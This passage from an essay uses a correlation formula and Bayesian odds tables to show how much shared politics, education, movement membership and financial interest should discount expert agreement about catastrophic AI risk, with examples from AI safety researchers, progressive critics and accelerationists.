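None of these philosophers gives a formula for the discount, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose n experts each estimate some number, such as how many years remain before AI can do most jobs. Assume that their errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ², which measures how large the errors typically are. Assume also that any two experts' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

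The variance of the experts' average is σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. For m independent experts it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Experts in the group | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

If the errors of any two members have correlation r, a group is never worth more than 1/r independent experts, however large it grows. If each error is the sum of a shared part and a private part, then at r = 0.05 the shared part is typically less than a quarter of the size of the whole error. Few people would notice so small a shared influence, but it makes 20 experts worth only about 10 independent ones.

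The formula also shows why a few dissenters can be valuable. Suppose errors correlate at 0.3 within each political group but not between groups. Eighteen experts on the left are then equivalent to 3.0 independent experts. Two on the right add another 1.5, which is more than any number of extra left-wing experts could add. To get this benefit, an outsider has to weight each group's average by the number of independent experts the group is equivalent to. Averaging all 20 answers equally loses most of this benefit, which is why a small minority of conservatives does little to cancel a field's average bias.

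Nobody can measure r from a single question, because experts who agree may share an error or may all be right. Their past forecasts would help if enough of them could now be checked against what happened. AI experts have made such forecasts about what systems would be able to do by a given year, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

### When a whole group gives its political answer

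Politics may also entirely determine a group's answer. Suppose an issue has probability b of being politically charged. If it is charged, every left-wing group affirms some claim and every right-wing group denies it, whether or not it is true. If the issue is not charged, each group judges independently, affirming the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. These numbers are only for illustration.

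A left-wing group then affirms a true claim with probability b + 0.8(1 − b), and a false one with probability b + 0.05(1 − b). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds by which the group's affirmation favours the claim. At b = 0.2 the odds are 0.84 / 0.24, or 3.5 to 1. The table gives the odds for several patterns of answers.

| What the groups say | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
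| One left group affirms | 16 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Two left groups affirm | 256 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| A left group affirms and a right group denies | 3.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| A right group affirms | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| A left group and a right group affirm | 256 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

How much these odds change an opinion depends on where it started. Someone who thought the claim had a 1 in 20 chance of being true would raise that to 46 percent at odds of 16 to 1, but only to 16 percent at 3.5 to 1.

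At b = 0.2, agreement from a second left-wing group adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first. At b = 0.5, it slightly weakens the case for the claim, because a second identical answer makes it more likely that politics produced both. A statement that goes against a group's politics, such as a right-wing group affirming the claim, keeps its full value as evidence at every level of b, because politics would have led the group to say the opposite.

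The odds of 256 to 1 for agreement between left and right are an upper limit, because they assume that the two groups have no other source of error in common. If there is a 1 percent chance that something else would make both affirm the claim regardless of the facts, the odds fall to about 52 to 1. At 5 percent, they are about 13 to 1. Peptic ulcers are an example of such a shared error, and the distrust of rich technology companies that Bernie Sanders shares with Steve Bannon might be another.

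### Why uniformity does not measure the effect of politics

A field's political make-up does not determine b, which concerns how its members' politics affects their answer on a particular issue. A field that is 95 percent left-wing need not give a political answer 95 percent of the time. For the number of Saturn's moons, b is close to zero even if every astronomer is a Democrat.

Studying a uniform group more closely will not reveal b either, because politics does not vary within it. A medical trial in which every patient took the drug would have the same problem. If they all recovered, nobody could tell whether they would have recovered anyway. Outsiders need to compare the group with people who know about as much but have different politics. They could also compare countries where the same profession leans different ways, or opinions from before and after an issue became partisan.

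Suppose such a comparison finds that politics and belief go together. The reason still matters:

| Why they go together | What one would expect to see | Effect on the value of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Politics shapes the belief | Equally informed people divide by politics, and their views change when party leaders' views do | Discount agreement within one political group |
| Evidence shapes both | People adopt the belief first and change their politics afterwards | No discount for politics |
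| A common cause, such as education, shapes both | The connection disappears among people with the same education | Discount only as far as the education may have passed on a mistake |

Imagine that a few universities attract left-leaning students and also teach courses on how AI could escape human control. Their graduates will be left-wing and worried about AI, although neither trait caused the other. Hiring conservatives who took the same courses would not provide an independent check, because they would have learned the same thing. An outsider would do better to consult experts who trained elsewhere. Agreement that comes from a shared education can still be correct, as it is among doctors who learned in medical school that germs cause disease.

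### Whether both parties affirm the same claim

Agreement between left and right is valuable only if both sides agree on the same thing, which is Miller's condition about shared terms. Miller cites an analysis of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. The conference's final document appeared to record a consensus, but the delegates had left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" loose enough for each government to interpret in its own way.

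"AI is dangerous" is at least as vague. One person may mean that AI will take jobs, and another that people will permanently lose control of it. If a left-wing group means the first and a right-wing group means the second, only one group supports each claim, and the 256 to 1 figure applies to neither. More precise wording can hide the same problem. Most Americans in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, but some of them may only want a person to check decisions about welfare benefits.

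Sanders and Bannon come closer to real agreement, since both spoke of potentially catastrophic risks. A better survey question would ask how likely a specific outcome is by a specific date, such as AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. Dismissals of the danger need the same care, since "the doomers are wrong" can mean that superintelligence is impossible, that it is decades away, or that companies will learn to control it. Someone who thinks it is decades away may disagree with the doomers only about timing.

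### People concerned about catastrophe

An outsider learns nothing about whether a camp is right by counting its members. People who expect catastrophe agree about it by definition, and anyone who changes their mind leaves the camp. To make a useful comparison, an outsider can start with a group defined by something else, such as publishing research on AI, and find out how many of its members expect catastrophe.

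We should discount agreement among people worried about AI risk only slightly for their shared left-wing politics, because effective altruists worry about AI far more than other AI researchers who are just as left-wing.

Agreement within a single movement should be discounted more than agreement within a political group. Many AI safety researchers have read the same books, argued with the same friends and taken money from the same funders. If their errors correlate at 0.3, a hundred of them provide about as much evidence as three independent experts. The figure of 0.3 is a guess, but zero correlation would be hard to believe.

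Temperament may be another common cause. A commenter in *ingroup deference*, an online discussion, suggests that effective altruists were open to science-fiction possibilities before they had thought much about them. The commenter counts this openness in the group's favour because more such possibilities have come up over the past decade or so. It is reasonable to use a track record this way, but a fair record would also include the strange possibilities the group took seriously that came to nothing.

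Concern from experts outside the movement, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the academics who answered the large surveys, is stronger evidence than concern from additional members. According to Timnit Gebru, Yoshua Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, which makes his opinion weaker evidence, but it still counts. Miller discusses a relevant distinction by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Followers who blindly repeat a guru add nothing to what the guru said, but someone who examines an argument critically is still partly independent, because they might have rejected it.

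### Progressive critics

Gebru, Émile Torres and other progressive critics distrust large technology companies, which could lead them to doubt any warning that makes those companies' products sound powerful. Sanders distrusts the same companies at least as much, yet he fears a catastrophe from AI. Left-wing politics does not determine someone's view of AI risk, so the critics deserve no heavy discount just for being on the left. They may need one for a narrower outlook they share, since many of them study the harms that AI already does, and talk of extinction draws attention away from their subject.

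The critics could point out that free-market writers such as Neil Chilson also think the case that AI could cause extinction is weak. Agreement between such different people may be weaker evidence than the arithmetic above suggests, because their separate biases could lead to the same answer, as they did with ulcers. A left-wing critic may dislike the companies that issue the warnings, while a libertarian may dislike the regulation that would follow if people believed them.

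The two sides may also be denying different claims. Gebru and Torres mainly criticise where the fear of AI catastrophe came from and whom it benefits. Chilson objects that the evidence for catastrophe consists of thought experiments. Only his objection bears directly on how likely catastrophe is, so the critics' agreement about the movement's history should hardly change an outsider's estimate of the danger.

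### Accelerationists

Accelerationists define themselves by the policy they favour. A member who came to expect catastrophe would usually have to abandon that policy and so leave the group. Those who remain therefore agree almost automatically that the danger is small, and the group loses the members whose change of mind would be most informative.

AI investors' politics may also matter less than their financial interest. Investing in AI gives people a reason to oppose regulation and a separate reason to think the product is safe. If the investment causes both opinions, an outsider who discounts investors' agreement because of their free-market politics is correcting for the wrong thing. Researchers could test this by comparing investors with people who support free markets just as strongly but own no shares in AI companies. If the non-investors are much more worried about AI, financial interest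 is the more likely cause. If they are just as calm, the cause could be shared politics, or both groups could be right.

An accelerationist who said the danger from AI was serious would deserve close attention, because neither politics nor money would explain the statement. David Sacks advised the leading AI companies to go ahead and slow down, but this is not an example, because he was calling the alarm a panic at the time.
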